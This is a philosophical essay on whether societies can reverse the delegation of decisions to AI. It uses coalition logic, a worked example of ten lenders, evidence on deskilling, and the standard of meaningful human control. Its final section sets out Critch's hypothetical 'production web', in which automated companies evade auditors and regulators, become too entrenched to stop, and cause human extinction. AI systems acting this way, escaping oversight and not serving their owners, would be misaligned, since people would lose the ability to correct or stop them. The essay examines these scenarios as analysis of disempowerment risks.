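Coalition logic, a formal language for describing what groups can bring about, gives the test an exact form. Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, developed it to analyse social procedures such as voting rules, and *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) sets out the central idea more briefly. A group is *effective* for a set of outcomes *X* if it can guarantee that the result will be one of them. In symbols:

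∃*s* ∀*t*: *o*(*s*, *t*) ∈ *X*

Here *s* is a joint plan for the group, *t* is anything that might happen outside the group, and *o*(*s*, *t*) is the result of the two. So the group has the ability if at least one plan works whatever happens outside, even if no one wants to carry out that plan or expects the others to.

No single lender can secure or prevent the outcome "at least five of the ten lenders employ loan officers". Five lenders can secure it by employing officers themselves, but they cannot prevent it, since the other five might employ officers. Six lenders can do either. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) calls the single lender's position full inability and the six lenders' position full control.

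Wang illustrates the difference with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. Neither player alone can guarantee a match or a mismatch, but together they can produce either.

In this test, the lending systems are part of the environment, along with borrowers, foreign banks and the state of the economy. A plan to bring back loan officers has to work whatever the systems do, even if one crashes or keeps approving loans after someone tries to stop it. Nobody has to decide whether a system has goals to apply the test.

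The test should cover only what might realistically happen. Taken literally, "whatever happens" is too strict, because an earthquake could ruin any plan. The test also becomes too easy if the group is too large. In Pauly's system, all the players together can secure any outcome that is not already ruled out, because nobody is left to oppose them. If the group were everyone on earth and nothing else could interfere, people would have kept control of almost anything physically possible. A judgement about reversibility should therefore name the group, such as the ten boards, or the ten boards and the legislature.

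Any judgement about whether people could still reverse the delegation should also specify what they would be restoring. Bringing back loan officers at all ten lenders is harder than letting a competent person overturn mistaken refusals again. A country that can no longer do the first might still be able to do the second, which probably matters more to the shopkeeper.

Pauly also defines a weaker ability, in which the group has an effective response to each thing that might happen but no single plan that works against all of them. In Matching Pennies, a player who saw the other coin first could always match it. A regulator who can see what lending software is doing can likewise choose a response to fit, but without that information the regulator needs a rule that works whatever the software does. A country can therefore lose control when it can no longer see what its systems do, even if it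 keeps all its legal powers.

### The ten lenders over time

Suppose all ten lenders delegated at the same time, under the original payoffs, so each earns 4 million a year instead of 10 million. If they all return to loan officers, each gains 6 million a year but first pays a one-off cost of 2 million for every year it has delegated. The cost rises because former officers move away or forget, and lenders build more of their business around the software. After year five, nobody is left who can train a loan officer.

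| When all ten return | One-off cost to each | Time to recover the cost | Can they still return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 2 million | 4 months | Yes |
| End of year 3 | 6 million | 1 year | Yes |
| End of year 5 | 10 million | 20 months | Yes, for the last time |
| Year 6 or later | Does not apply | Does not apply | No |

A lender that returns with the others at the end of year five has lost 40 million compared with never delegating: 30 million in earnings and 10 million for the return. Returning is still well worth the cost. If the trainers had stayed and the cost had kept rising at the same rate, a return after 12 years would have cost 24 million and paid for itself in four years. But the lenders can no longer return once the last trainers leave, and that departure may not show up in any lender's accounts.

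A board looking only at its own options would not notice the deadline for lenders to return together. A lender that returned alone after three years would pay 6 million and then earn 3 million a year less than if it had kept delegating. Returning alone is a bad idea in year two and would still look like one in year ten, but by then the lenders could no longer return together.

The boards may also stop wanting to return before they become unable to. If they care only about next year's earnings, they would support a joint return until its cost reached 6 million, at the end of year three. In years four and five they would prefer to carry on, so by their own preferences there would be no collective-action failure. The legislature could still require a return in those years.

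Pauly describes a way to find the situations from which a group can eventually reach an outcome. The method starts with the situations in which the outcome already holds, then adds every situation from which the group can be sure of reaching one of them in one step. It repeats this with the larger set until there is nothing left to add. For the ten lenders, the final set includes years one to five but not year six.

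Pauly treats the ability to *maintain* a condition separately. During the first five years, the lenders could have paid a few trainers to continue teaching, which would have kept a return possible without committing anyone to it.

### Costly or impossible?

Writers on disempowerment sometimes call recovery impossible when they have shown only that nobody will choose to invest in it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines governments that use AI to respond to one visible crisis after another until the experts who could plan ahead have left. Sahoo calls recovery "structurally infeasible" at that point, but also writes that an institution "could theoretically rebuild" the expertise, though rational institutions will not make the investment.

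Those institutions are unwilling rather than unable to recover. If all of them would gain by recovering together, they are in the same position as the ten lenders in year four. In Sahoo's simulations, the point of no return comes after 15 to 20 years without countermeasures and after 25 to 35 years with common ones, such as ways for people to contest decisions. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not observations of real governments.

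People have also recovered skills they appeared to have lost. In the 2000s, the United States needed more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. The agency did relearn the process, but it took years and tens of millions of dollars. The agency had advantages lenders would lack, including a government budget and no competitors to take its customers in the meantime.

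Real lenders might manage something similar after year five by approving a random sample of the applications their software would refuse, seeing which borrowers repaid, and using the results to teach new officers. This would be slow, and the lenders would lose money on many of the loans. So in a real country, losing the last trainers would probably make a return much more expensive but not impossible. The example assumes a sharp limit to make the difference between the two conditions easy to see.

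A return is impossible if the group cannot raise the money for it or would not survive paying. It also depends on how much time is available. A country might be able to train a new generation of loan officers in five years but be unable to find any within a month of a serious software failure. Anyone who claims that a return is possible should therefore say who would carry it out, how, and how long it would take.

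Anyone who claims that reversal is impossible bears just as heavy a burden of proof. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that each step from delegation to permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence. Showing that ten lenders have delegated all their decisions supports only the first step.

### An ability that nobody can organise

The main objection to the test is that a group may have a plan that would work but no way to agree on it. It seems strange to say such a group is in control.

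Virginia Held's *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) distinguishes between a group's ability to act and its ability to decide how. In her example, several strangers watch one person beat another to death, though two or more of them could have stopped the attack. Held thought we could hold the group responsible for failing to act if any reasonable person could see what to do. If that was not obvious, she thought we could hold them responsible only for failing to organise themselves to decide.

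Christian List and Philip Pettit explain in *Group Agency* (2011) why deciding together is difficult. They argue that a group can be an agent, as companies and states often are, if it is organised to form judgements and goals and act on them. Taking a majority vote on each question doesn't always achieve this, because the results can conflict. Suppose the ten boards agree to bring back loan officers only if doing so is both necessary and affordable. Four boards think it is both, three think it is only necessary, and three think it is only affordable. Seven boards then accept each condition, but six vote against bringing the officers back. A group that can't resolve such conflicts can't reliably act on its own reasons.

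Some groups have both the ability to get a result by acting together and the organisation to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) gives the example of the council of the early European Economic Community. Its six member states had 17 votes between them and needed 12 to pass a proposal from the Commission. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, so they could pass a proposal together, but none could pass or block one alone. They also had regular meetings and an agreed way of counting votes, which the ten boards lack.

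People may also not know which plan to follow. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* distinguishes ability that depends only on the available actions from ability that also depends on knowledge. In its example, two generals can take a fortress only by attacking simultaneously. If they can't agree on a time, they still have actions that would win together, but neither knows when to attack.

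Philosophers disagree about how much organisation or knowledge joint ability requires. *Joint Abilities* (Albertzart 2025) compares several definitions. Stephanie Collins requires only that each member can play a part in a pattern of behaviour that would reliably produce the outcome. Anne Schwenkenbecher adds that the members must be able, at least in principle, to combine their actions intentionally. Felix Pinkert's definition is stricter. It requires either that one pattern stands out and each member believes their own part is needed, or that the members have an earlier joint action available that would put them in this position.

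In the first five years, the ten lenders have the ability to reverse the delegation together on Collins's definition, and almost certainly on Schwenkenbecher's. It is less clear on Pinkert's, because they might all see that bringing back loan officers is the answer but disagree about how many officers each should hire or which refusals a person must review. In that case, they would first need to agree, which they could do by meeting.

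Albertzart objects that a mere collection of people is not an agent, so it cannot choose to use an ability. If enough clumsy darts players throw at a board, one of them will almost certainly hit the bullseye, but Albertzart denies that they have a joint ability to hit it. This counts against saying that a group controls every result it might produce. The objection matters less for the lenders, who would be carrying out an agreement rather than relying on large numbers and luck.

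Still, a test that required the group to be organised already would be too strict. Every group that fails to act together lacks some organisation that would have helped, so every such failure would count as an inability. By this test, the owners of the fishing boats that emptied their fishing ground could never have saved it, even if they met every evening and could have discussed a limit on catches.

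Using Albertzart's own account as the test would create a similar problem. Albertzart treats joint ability as a relation between agents. In Albertzart's account, each agent's specific ability to act with particular others depends partly on whether those others are willing, so if nine boards refuse to cooperate, the tenth lacks the specific ability to return together with them. That is a reasonable description of the tenth board, but if the group's ability also disappeared whenever its members refused to use it, people could never fail to do something they were able to do together. The test needs what Albertzart calls general ability, which people can have even when circumstances prevent them from using it.

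A better reply to the objection is that organising is itself something people can do. Pinkert's definition and Pauly's procedure for finding what a group can eventually achieve both allow for this as an earlier step. The leading example in *Joint Moral Duties* (Schwenkenbecher 2014) is a real accident in which passers-by tried to lift a burning car off a trapped motorcyclist. They failed until eight of them lifted together. They had no leader or agreed plan at the start, but they got organised in time.

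The deadline for reversing the delegation is earlier because organising takes time. If the ten lenders need two years to negotiate an agreement and the last trainers stay until the end of year five, negotiations have to start by the end of year three. A group that starts in year four still has people who could train loan officers, but they will have left before it reaches an agreement.

Schwenkenbecher thinks that joint ability comes in degrees and that a group can lose it from one moment to the next. She considers it rather low for a very large, scattered group such as the citizens of all industrialised countries. The ten lenders are a much easier case because they know one another and can meet. But they may need the state's help, since competition law often forbids rivals to agree on limits to technical development, as the European Union's treaties do explicitly. A legislature can require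 what the lenders could not lawfully agree among themselves, and it already has a procedure for deciding.

These replies don't fully answer the objection. People who could reverse the delegation only after a great effort to organise have less control than people who already have the institutions to do it. A group that can no longer reverse it at all has certainly lost control, but one that still can may or may not be organised enough to count as being in control, so the test is more conclusive when reversal is impossible.

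### What wears the ability away

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and similar systems, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation erodes the skills people need to take over from it. People who monitor an automatic process get little practice at running it. They usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than ordinary work requires. Bainbridge also noted that the monitors of her time had learned the job by doing it by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

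Her last point applies most directly to the lenders. In year one, a manager who reviews a refusal may have spent twenty years as a loan officer, but by year ten the reviewer may never have approved a loan. Bainbridge suggested that operators might run a process by hand briefly in every shift, and lenders could give their staff some applications to decide without the software. She argued from existing research and experience, so her article does not establish how quickly any particular skill fades.

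The clinical study that the International AI Safety Report cites gives some idea of the speed. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four centres in Poland that began using AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors find growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a relative fall of about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

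The study does not prove that using AI caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues used existing records and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. The doctors were also busier, with the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rising from 795 to 1,382. The study also did not test whether the doctors' detection rates recovered with practice, which is the evidence most needed to judge reversibility.

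Skills also fade at different rates. Stephen Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Judging a loan application is more like the mental tasks, though a small study of pilots is weak evidence about lending.

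A country can keep a skill that most of its organisations have lost if someone else still practises it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars when satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary, then resumed in 2015 because of worries about cyberattacks. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. Similarly, a few rural cooperatives that still employed loan officers could make it possible for all ten lenders to go back to using them.

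The ability can also become harder to use because of *lock-in*, in which people stay with a technology because so many others already use it. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave a numerical example in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B is worth 4, so the first adopter chooses A. Each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, but B gains value faster. After 50 adoptions, A is worth 15 to the next adopter, while B would have been worth 19 if the earlier adopters had chosen it. Because they all chose A, B is still worth only 4, and the next adopter chooses A as well.

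Everyone in this example could do better by changing together, so lock-in alone does not remove their collective ability to change. Sweden showed this in 1967, when it moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right early one Sunday morning. A driver who changed sides alone would have caused a crash, but the government could change the rule for everyone at once. The switch required years of preparation and new signs, buses and road layouts. It went ahead even though a large majority had voted against it in 1955.

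Some economists doubt that bad lock-in is common. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for its most famous example, the supposedly inferior QWERTY keyboard, was weak. They also pointed out that if a change would bring large gains, someone can often profit by organising it. A bank that bought several of the ten lenders might organise a return to human loan officers, as long as it found people to train them.

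Swedish drivers could switch sides together because the right-hand side of the road was available. Lenders that have been locked into using AI for ten years can return to human loan officers together only if someone still knows how to do the job. That knowledge gradually disappears while lock-in keeps each lender from returning alone.

### Four verdicts

How people chose determines whether a collective-action failure led to an outcome, but whether they could still reverse it depends on what they can do now. Each question can be answered yes or no, which gives four possible combinations.

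| | Collective ability kept | Collective ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| **A collective-action failure led to the outcome** | *Failure to act together.* The ten lenders in years one to five would all gain by returning, and they still can. | *Loss of collective control through a failure to act together.* The same ten lenders from year six would still like to return, but nobody can train loan officers. |
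| **No collective-action failure led to it** | *Delegation by choice.* The shared cost is small, so all ten lenders prefer the software, and other firms still train loan officers. | *Loss of collective control without a failure to act together.* A single national lender prefers the software and lets its last trainers retire. |

The ten lenders pass from the first verdict to the second without making a new decision. Competition leads them to delegate in year one and to put off a joint return each year after that. The last trainers retire at the end of year five. Until then, the country has a coordination problem that an enforceable agreement would solve. From year six, the same agreement would achieve nothing because there would be no loan officers to hire.

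The lenders could have avoided this cheaply by paying for a small training school. If the school cost 1 million a year and a joint return was worth 6 million a year to each lender, any one of them could sensibly have paid for the whole school, as long as it expected the others to return eventually. But a lender that expected the others never to agree would have considered the school a waste of money. If all ten expected this, none of them would pay, the trainers would leave, and a joint return would become impossible.

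## Applying the standard of meaningful human control to an economy

A group that could still reverse its delegation may have little control over what its AI systems do in the meantime. Philosophers and engineers developed a standard for this kind of control, called *meaningful human control*, for single machines such as drones and cars. A system meets the standard if it responds to the relevant human reasons and if some person understands it and can answer for it. Applying the standard to the ten lenders shows fairly exactly what is missing, but some arrangements that involve no AI also fail the standard.

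### Where the standard came from

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, as Liu and Xu (2025) recount in *Human-controllable AI*. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on weapons that choose and attack targets without further human involvement. Critics feared that if such a weapon killed civilians by mistake, nobody would have had enough control to be responsible. Most governments like the principle, but Liu and Xu find that governments still don't share a definition of it, and the United States has objected that the phrase is subjective.

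Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offered a definition that much later work builds on. They argue that having a person in the process is not enough, since an operator may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They start from guidance control, which the learner driver in Fischer and Ravizza's example has over her turn, and extend it to decisions that people carry out through machines. Under their definition, a system must meet two conditions, tracking and tracing.

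*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons, so that if those reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently, in a way that suited them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this from Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. A good record is therefore not enough to show tracking. They describe software that correctly sorted pictures of wolves and huskies by the snow behind the wolves, and so would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Lending software could likewise meet its default target for years by relying on applicants' postcodes.

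*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may justly hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which everyone means well but nobody meets the condition. The programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

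Reasons also differ in how directly they bear on what a machine does. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) distinguishes near reasons, such as wanting to brake now, from distant ones, such as wanting to arrive safely. Its example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on its "autopilot" setting failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car tracked the driver's near reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. It did not track his wish to arrive safely, because it neither detected the lorry nor slowed to a halt when he ignored its warnings. Laws and social norms are more distant still, so a government can have some control over a car through traffic rules.

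### One system, one lender, one market

When a manager at one of the ten lenders wants fewer defaults, she changes the target and the software approves fewer loans. The software tracks that immediate reason well, but it is worse at tracking the lender's more distant reason, which is to lend to people who will repay. If it ignores the shopkeeper's local reputation, it would refuse him whether or not he was reliable.

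Suppose every lender corrects this. Each lender's software now considers references from an applicant's suppliers, and one executive at each lender learns the software's limits thoroughly and accepts responsibility for its decisions. All ten AI systems then meet both conditions.

A whole lender, including its board, managers, staff and software, can also meet the conditions for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a pilot should check before a flight that the equipment will let him do what he should, and a board could make a similar check before it delegates. The lender's conduct tracks the board's reasons, because the board weighed costs and rivals and would have kept its officers if the software had cost over 3 million more a year.

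The market is different. To test whether it tracks the boards' reasons, suppose each board comes to value loan officers for their own sake, at *w* million a year for every lender that employs them, including its own. Under the original payoffs, a lender still gains 3 million by delegating, but its board now also loses *w* million because one fewer lender employs officers. If all ten lenders delegate, each board is worse off by 6 million in earnings plus 10*w* million from the loss of the officers it values.

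| Value of officers to each board, per lender (*w*) | Gain to a board from delegating | Loss to each board if all ten delegate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | All delegate |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | All delegate |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 35 | All delegate |
| 3.1 | −0.1 | 37 | None delegates |

When *w* is 2.9, the boards have almost six times as much reason to avoid the outcome as at the start, but the outcome is the same. It changes only when delegating no longer benefits each board individually. So the market responds to the boards' reasons, but only to the part that each board can act on alone. Like the Tesla, it tracks near reasons but not a distant one that everybody involved shares.

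A market can fail in this way even when the boards are content with the outcome. In the variant where each delegation costs every lender only 0.2 million, all ten prefer the outcome in which all delegate. If *w* rose to 1, each board would value the outcome with officers at 20 million and the one without at 12 million, but all ten would still delegate because each would gain 2.8 million by doing so. The original outcome therefore matched the boards' preferences by luck.

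Tracing fails as well. Ten executives each understand one lender and answer for it, but none has the data or much reason to study all ten together. The best candidate is someone at the software company, which supplies every lender and could see the combined pattern of refusals. But the company probably thinks the lenders are responsible for lending decisions, much as the programmers thought the commanders were responsible.

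### Traffic jams and battleships

The same reasoning applies where there is no AI. Every driver in a traffic jam controls her own car. If all of them came to hate jams twice as much, most would still drive, because a driver who switches to the bus barely shortens the jam and gets to work later. Before the First World War, the British and German governments each directed their own navy, but nobody directed the race to build battleships between them.

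The lenders' market also failed the standard before lenders adopted the software, because nobody was responsible for the country's lending as a whole. A market's failure to meet the standard is therefore not enough to show that AI took control away from people, since it may only show that the market is competitive.

One reply is to accept this. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, apply the standard to city streets that automated cars share with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. In their account, a "system" can be any set of people, machines and infrastructure that matters to a control problem, and they treat coordination problems as questions about who should control which part. On that approach, it is not absurd to conclude that a traffic jam lacks meaningful human control, since nobody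 chose it. But anyone who calls the lenders' case a loss of control must still show that people had more control earlier.

Markets run by people may have tracked the public's reasons even when nobody directed them. Suppose the public came to see it as unfair to refuse loans to shopkeepers with irregular incomes. Loan officers are members of the public, and many of them would have bent the rules a little further without being told to, so lending would have shifted. Once software makes the decisions, the same change of opinion has no effect until somebody alters a target. Delegation can therefore weaken tracking even in a market that nobody ever directed. It could also limit the effect of loan officers' prejudices, which influenced lending without any instruction too. And if the legislature does pass a new rule, ten software systems may follow it more reliably than thousands of officers would.

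Another reply is that the standard does not apply to markets. People design and deploy a weapon for a purpose, but nobody deploys a market, so complaining that it tracks no one's reasons would be misplaced. This reply is more convincing for an arms race than for lending, because legislatures decide who may lend and on what terms. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves count legal rules and social practices as part of what keeps a machine under control.

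### A regulator who answers for the whole

The most promising reply is that someone could be responsible for the market as a whole. Suppose a financial regulator can see every application and refusal at all ten lenders, and can fine any lender that delegates. A fine of 3.5 million a year turns the 3 million gain from delegating into a loss of 0.5 million, so all ten keep their officers. If the regulator would impose the fine when citizens wanted loan officers and lift it when they did not, the country's lending would track the citizens' reasons. If the head of the regulator also understood the combined effect of the ten lenders' decisions, and knew that people would hold her responsible for it, the market would meet both conditions, even with the lenders competing as hard as before.

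This is consistent with earlier uses of the standard. Mecacci and colleagues accept that a policymaker who regulates software can be among the people who control it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that people can improve control by changing a machine's surroundings, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes so that the cars never meet a cyclist. The fine changes the lenders' surroundings in a similar way.

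The traffic jam also differs from the arms race because it can have a regulator. A city can charge people for driving at busy times, but no authority stands above rival states. States can sometimes limit an arms race by agreement. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, and for some years their fleets reflected a shared wish to spend less. But no single person was accountable for the result, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. When control is missing in these cases, it is because there is no rule-maker whom the competitors have to obey. That was true of battleships, so in this respect the failure comes from competition rather than from AI.

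A market should not pass just because it has a regulator, though. Tracing requires only that someone be in a position to understand the system, so a government could point to an agency that has never looked at lending software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not be satisfied with that. They doubt that military commanders can judge an autonomous weapon properly just because official procedure requires them to, and they think a legal duty achieves little if the person who has it does not feel responsible. A regulator who learns about lending only from summaries that the lenders' software produces is in a similar position.

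### Whose reasons count?

The definition of tracking requires only that the reasons be human. They can belong to an operator, a designer or a legislator, and they can be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who carries out a deliberate unlawful attack, knowing that the weapon cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon is under meaningful human control, and the commander is guilty. By the same logic, a single national lender would meet the standard at all three levels if its chief executive understood its software, answered for it and had decided to refuse loans to every shopkeeper.

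So anyone judging the lenders has to specify whose reasons the market should track. It tracks successful borrowers' reasons fairly well, because a borrower who wants a lower rate or a quicker answer can go to another lender. Refused applicants have nowhere better to go. Citizens who care about fair access to credit, or about having someone who could take over if the software failed, can influence lending mainly through the law. The boards' reasons conflict, because each board wants to save money but would also like the country to have loan officers.

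Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system must track *normative* reasons, which are considerations that really count for or against an action, whatever motivates the people involved. On this view, the shopkeeper's reliability is a reason to lend to him even if nobody at the lender cares about it. But Veluwenkamp also points out that if such reasons are the same for everyone, as many consequentialists believe, we can't tell who controls a system from the fact that it tracks them.

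A possible answer is that people have different reasons because they have different roles. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend the standard this way in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. A lender's director has a special reason to protect the firm, and a financial regulator has one to protect access to credit. If that is right, the regulator's reasons are more relevant to judging the whole market, though this doesn't settle what she should do when borrowers and refused applicants want opposite things.

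Mecacci and colleagues give a reason for a legislature to settle it. They consider a proposal to program automated cars to drive as people do, which would include breaking some speed limits. This might make the cars easier for others to predict, but the manufacturers would be changing a legislature's rule without democratic authority. The company that supplies the ten lenders has similar power, because its engineers can decide for the whole country how heavily an irregular income counts against an applicant. A legislature at least has a recognised way of deciding between people who disagree. Its decisions may still take some control from individuals, as Mecacci and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss moving control from road users to the state. For example, borrowers who prefer an instant decision by software would lose that option if the law banned it.

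### Extending the standard to institutions

Researchers have tried to widen the standard beyond one operator and one machine. In *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed *comprehensive human oversight*, which combines control over the machine itself, control within the organisation that uses it and control by the institutions that govern that organisation. In the lenders' country, each lender has good control over its machine and could have good internal control, so the gap is in governance. An army's chain of command leads up to a government, but each of the ten lenders has a separate chain that ends with its own board. Somebody would have to create the governing level before anyone could examine how well it worked.

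Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for:

- The people and the AI have an explicit range of situations in which they ought to operate, which takes account of morality as well as technical limits.
- They have compatible pictures of the task and of each other.
- Each person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
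- Explicit links connect what the AI does to people who know that they are morally responsible.

One example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues resembles the lenders. An employer uses software to score video interviews and sets the pass mark, but neither the employer nor the candidates receive an explanation of the scores. The researchers consider one such arrangement at a time. Of the four properties, the match between responsibility and power is the most useful for a market. It implies that no single lender should be held responsible for the whole country's lending, which it cannot change, and that a legislature should not blame a regulator for the market while denying her the data or the power to fine.

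Baum and colleagues consider AI agents that take too many small actions for anyone to approve one by one. They propose that the person in charge set rules in advance for the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand over to a person. Afterwards she inspects the records and revises the rules. In their main example, an AI agent manages the correspondence of a researcher who leads a group. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week its refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision. The researcher cares about mentoring, and no single refusal would have alerted her to the problem.

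Any of the ten lenders could use this method. A lender's rules might require that a person review every refusal of an applicant who had repaid an earlier loan, and that the board be alerted if refusals of self-employed people rose by a fifth in a month. This would help the lender's software track distant reasons that a target for loan defaults leaves out. Baum and colleagues warn that such rules and records can also make it look as though someone is exercising control when nobody is. They propose that the person who sets the rules answer for harms within her role even when she is not at fault.

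Competition puts pressure on these rules, as it did on the loan officers, because each application sent to a person adds to a lender's costs. Baum and colleagues also argue that an organisation that cannot oversee a high-risk system in this way should delay using it, and they think current systems probably fall short. The advice is reasonable, but under the original payoffs a lender that followed it alone would give up 3 million a year.

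They explicitly leave aside cases where several people share oversight, where AI agents negotiate with one another, or where an institution rather than a person is in charge. That excludes the market and, read strictly, each lender too. Still, it is fairly clear how a regulator could adapt the idea. She could set minimum rules for all ten lenders on handing decisions to a person, and require them to keep records in a common form so that she could combine them. If all ten refuse the shopkeeper, only the combined records show that nobody in the country will lend to him, because each lender records only its own refusal. Somebody at the agency would still have to notice him in those records and know enough about lending to see that he was a good risk.

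## Whether better AI or better coordination would have prevented it

One way to choose between the two descriptions of the ten lenders is to ask what would have prevented the outcome. If the country would have kept its loan officers with AI systems that all did what their deployers wanted, the fault seems to lie in the systems. If it would have kept them with lenders that could make binding agreements, the lenders failed to act together. Courts similarly ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's carelessness.

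### Changing one thing at a time

The lenders' software already does what they tell it, so testing both better AI and better coordination requires starting with worse software. Suppose the software sometimes approves loans that its lender told it to refuse, costing each lender that uses it 1 million a year. Under the original payoffs, delegating would then gain a lender 2 million instead of 3 million.

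| | Lenders cannot make binding agreements | Lenders can make binding agreements |
|---|---|---|
| **Software sometimes ignores instructions** | All ten delegate and earn 3 million each | None delegates, and each earns 10 million |
| **Software follows every instruction** | All ten delegate and earn 4 million each | None delegates, and each earns 10 million |

Better software makes each lender 1 million a year richer, but it does not lead any lender to keep its officers. Binding agreements keep the officers in their jobs whichever version of the software is on sale. On these payoffs, the officers were removed because the lenders failed to cooperate, and better AI would not have prevented their removal.

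The officers would also have kept their jobs if the software had been much worse. No board would have bought it knowing that its mistakes would cost the lender more than 3 million a year. Making AI more obedient can therefore help bring about an outcome like this one, because it removes a reason to keep people involved.

In the variant where each delegation costs every lender only 0.2 million, neither better AI nor better coordination among the lenders prevents the outcome, because the lenders don't want an agreement. An agreement that prevented it would have to include people who lose from the delegation, such as the shopkeeper, and in practice that means a law. Anyone who claims that coordination would have prevented an outcome should therefore say who would have had to coordinate.

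The test doesn't always pick out a single cause. A forest fire may need both a dropped match and a dry summer, so removing either would prevent it. Finding a remedy also doesn't always show what went wrong. A sprinkler might have put out a kitchen fire even though the lack of one didn't start it.

### The production web

The best-known argument about these two remedies began in March 2021 with Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that no single AI system or organisation dominates. Critch imagines software that can do a manager's job. Companies that use it make decisions and deals faster, and the rest fall behind. Mostly automated companies in construction, utilities and similar industries trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Their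 human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

For a while people live well because the web sells them goods at very low prices. The low prices also make the companies hard to challenge in court, since competition law often measures harm by its effect on consumers. The companies pay one another in digital currencies, which leave auditors little to examine. Even board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies are too well defended and too necessary to stop. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

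Critch then retells the story in two variations that end the same way. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the other, banks automate quickly enough to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But the companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries either relax theirs or decline.

He calls such a process *robust* because it continues when someone interferes with part of it, and *agent-agnostic* because it doesn't depend on who does which step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Sometimes persuading the whole group to go elsewhere is easier than persuading one person to leave it.

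Competitive pressure similarly keeps the production web growing. Even if one company held back, or one AI system worked better, other companies would still automate. Critch accepts that the extinction could also be explained as the combined result of many companies' actions, with none mainly responsible. He thinks the two explanations are compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the same body, and that each suggests a remedy. People could give every AI system and company a strong preference against pushing humans aside, or reduce the competitive pressure and create more cooperative ways of doing business. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

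A reader who admired Critch's post objected that its stories assume companies always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may resist automation. The process Critch describes is robust only if companies that hold back fall behind.

### Would obedient companies let this happen?

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the companies in the story weren't doing what their owners wanted. A company that served its shareholders would also automate and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would give them the proceeds. In his view, competition explains why companies produce so much, but not why their owners stop benefiting. If food or oxygen ran short, a company that served its shareholders would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. If an AI chief executive saw disaster coming, it would explain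 the danger to the board and ask for help preventing it. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, also thought the story depended on ordinary misalignment.

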